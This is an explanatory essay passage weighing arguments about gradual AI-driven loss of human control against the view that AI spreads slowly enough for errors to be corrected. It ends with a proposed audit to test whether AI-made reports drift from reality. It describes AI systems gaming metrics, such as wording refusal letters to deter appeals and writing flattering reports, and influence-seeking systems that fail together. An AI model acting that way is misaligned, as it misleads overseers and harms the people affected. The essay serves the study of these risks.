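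A benefits agency might reward an AI system for reducing successful appeals. The system could do this by making better decisions, but it could also learn which wording in a refusal letter discourages people from appealing. Successful appeals would fall either way, and if AI also wrote the agency's quarterly report, the minister would read about a steady improvement in both cases.

The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more sudden failure, in which some AI systems learn to seek influence because it helps them score well. A shock such as a war or a cyberattack then makes many automated systems fail together, when people can no longer manage without them.

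*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains why institutions might not correct themselves even if no AI schemes against anyone. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If most of its revenue comes from AI companies, it loses less by ignoring its citizens. The economy could keep growing while ordinary people lost influence. People might then try to use the state to restrain the companies, but the companies would also have more power over the state.

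### Why there may be time to correct errors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a more reassuring conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing an AI method from using it in products, and both from the changes organisations must make to benefit from those products. The later stages are slow. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

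Slow adoption would expose errors while the stakes are still limited. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They think an AI that badly misunderstood its goals would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone gave it important ones. Competition helps too, because a company whose self-driving cars crash will lose its permits, and its customers will move to a safer rival. Organisations can also control a system without having a person watch every output, by restricting what it has access to, adding automatic cut-offs and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer many developers to a few, because a few dominant systems create single points of failure.

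They take seriously AI risks such as inequality and concentrated power. Their disagreement with Christiano and with Kulveit and colleagues is about four premises, each of which researchers could investigate.

| Premise in dispute | Observation favouring gradual loss | Observation favouring time to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether measures stay close to reality | AI-made scores improve while independent checks do not | Both improve, or people find the gap and close it |
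| How fast AI takes over important decisions | Institutions expand its role before outcomes from earlier uses arrive | Institutions wait for those outcomes and act on them |
| Whether competition rewards real performance | Providers with hidden failures keep their customers | Providers with worse real outcomes lose business |
| Whether institutions fail separately | The same fault appears in many places at once | Faults differ, and unaffected institutions expose them |

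The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI companies, at least, can hand work over to AI within months. But they face few of the obstacles that slow hospitals down, so their experience is weak evidence of how fast AI will spread elsewhere.

Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee that errors will be corrected. Patriot had been in service for about 20 years when it shot down the Tornado, and its faults had appeared in tests. The Home Office took a year and a half after its pilot to put asylum summaries into general use, and then checked only a tiny share of them. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about self-driving cars, whose crashes everyone can see. Their argument is weaker for asylum summaries, because claimants can't choose another provider and don't see the document that may have harmed them.

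Christiano's argument has a different weakness. In the Horizon and Robodebt cases, institutions believed false reports for years, but outsiders eventually exposed the errors. The outcome he describes would require AI to weaken, or at least outpace, the courts, journalists and rival institutions that expose such errors, and nobody has shown that this is happening.

A laboratory could test the first premise on its own research. Each year, researchers who had not seen the AI's assessments could try to reproduce 300 randomly chosen AI-led projects without using the same models. Suppose that 95 per cent of projects were rated sound in AI-made reports in the first year and 98 per cent in the third, while the share that the researchers could reproduce fell from 90 to 80 per cent. That fall would be too large to blame on chance, but managers relying on the reports would have seen only an improvement.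 At a week per project, the work would occupy six or seven researchers full time.

There will never be 300 cases of a rare and irreversible decision, so researchers would have to study near misses instead. They would need to know whether a planned check or luck prevented harm in each one, and nobody outside the US military knows which it was for the Chinese ship.
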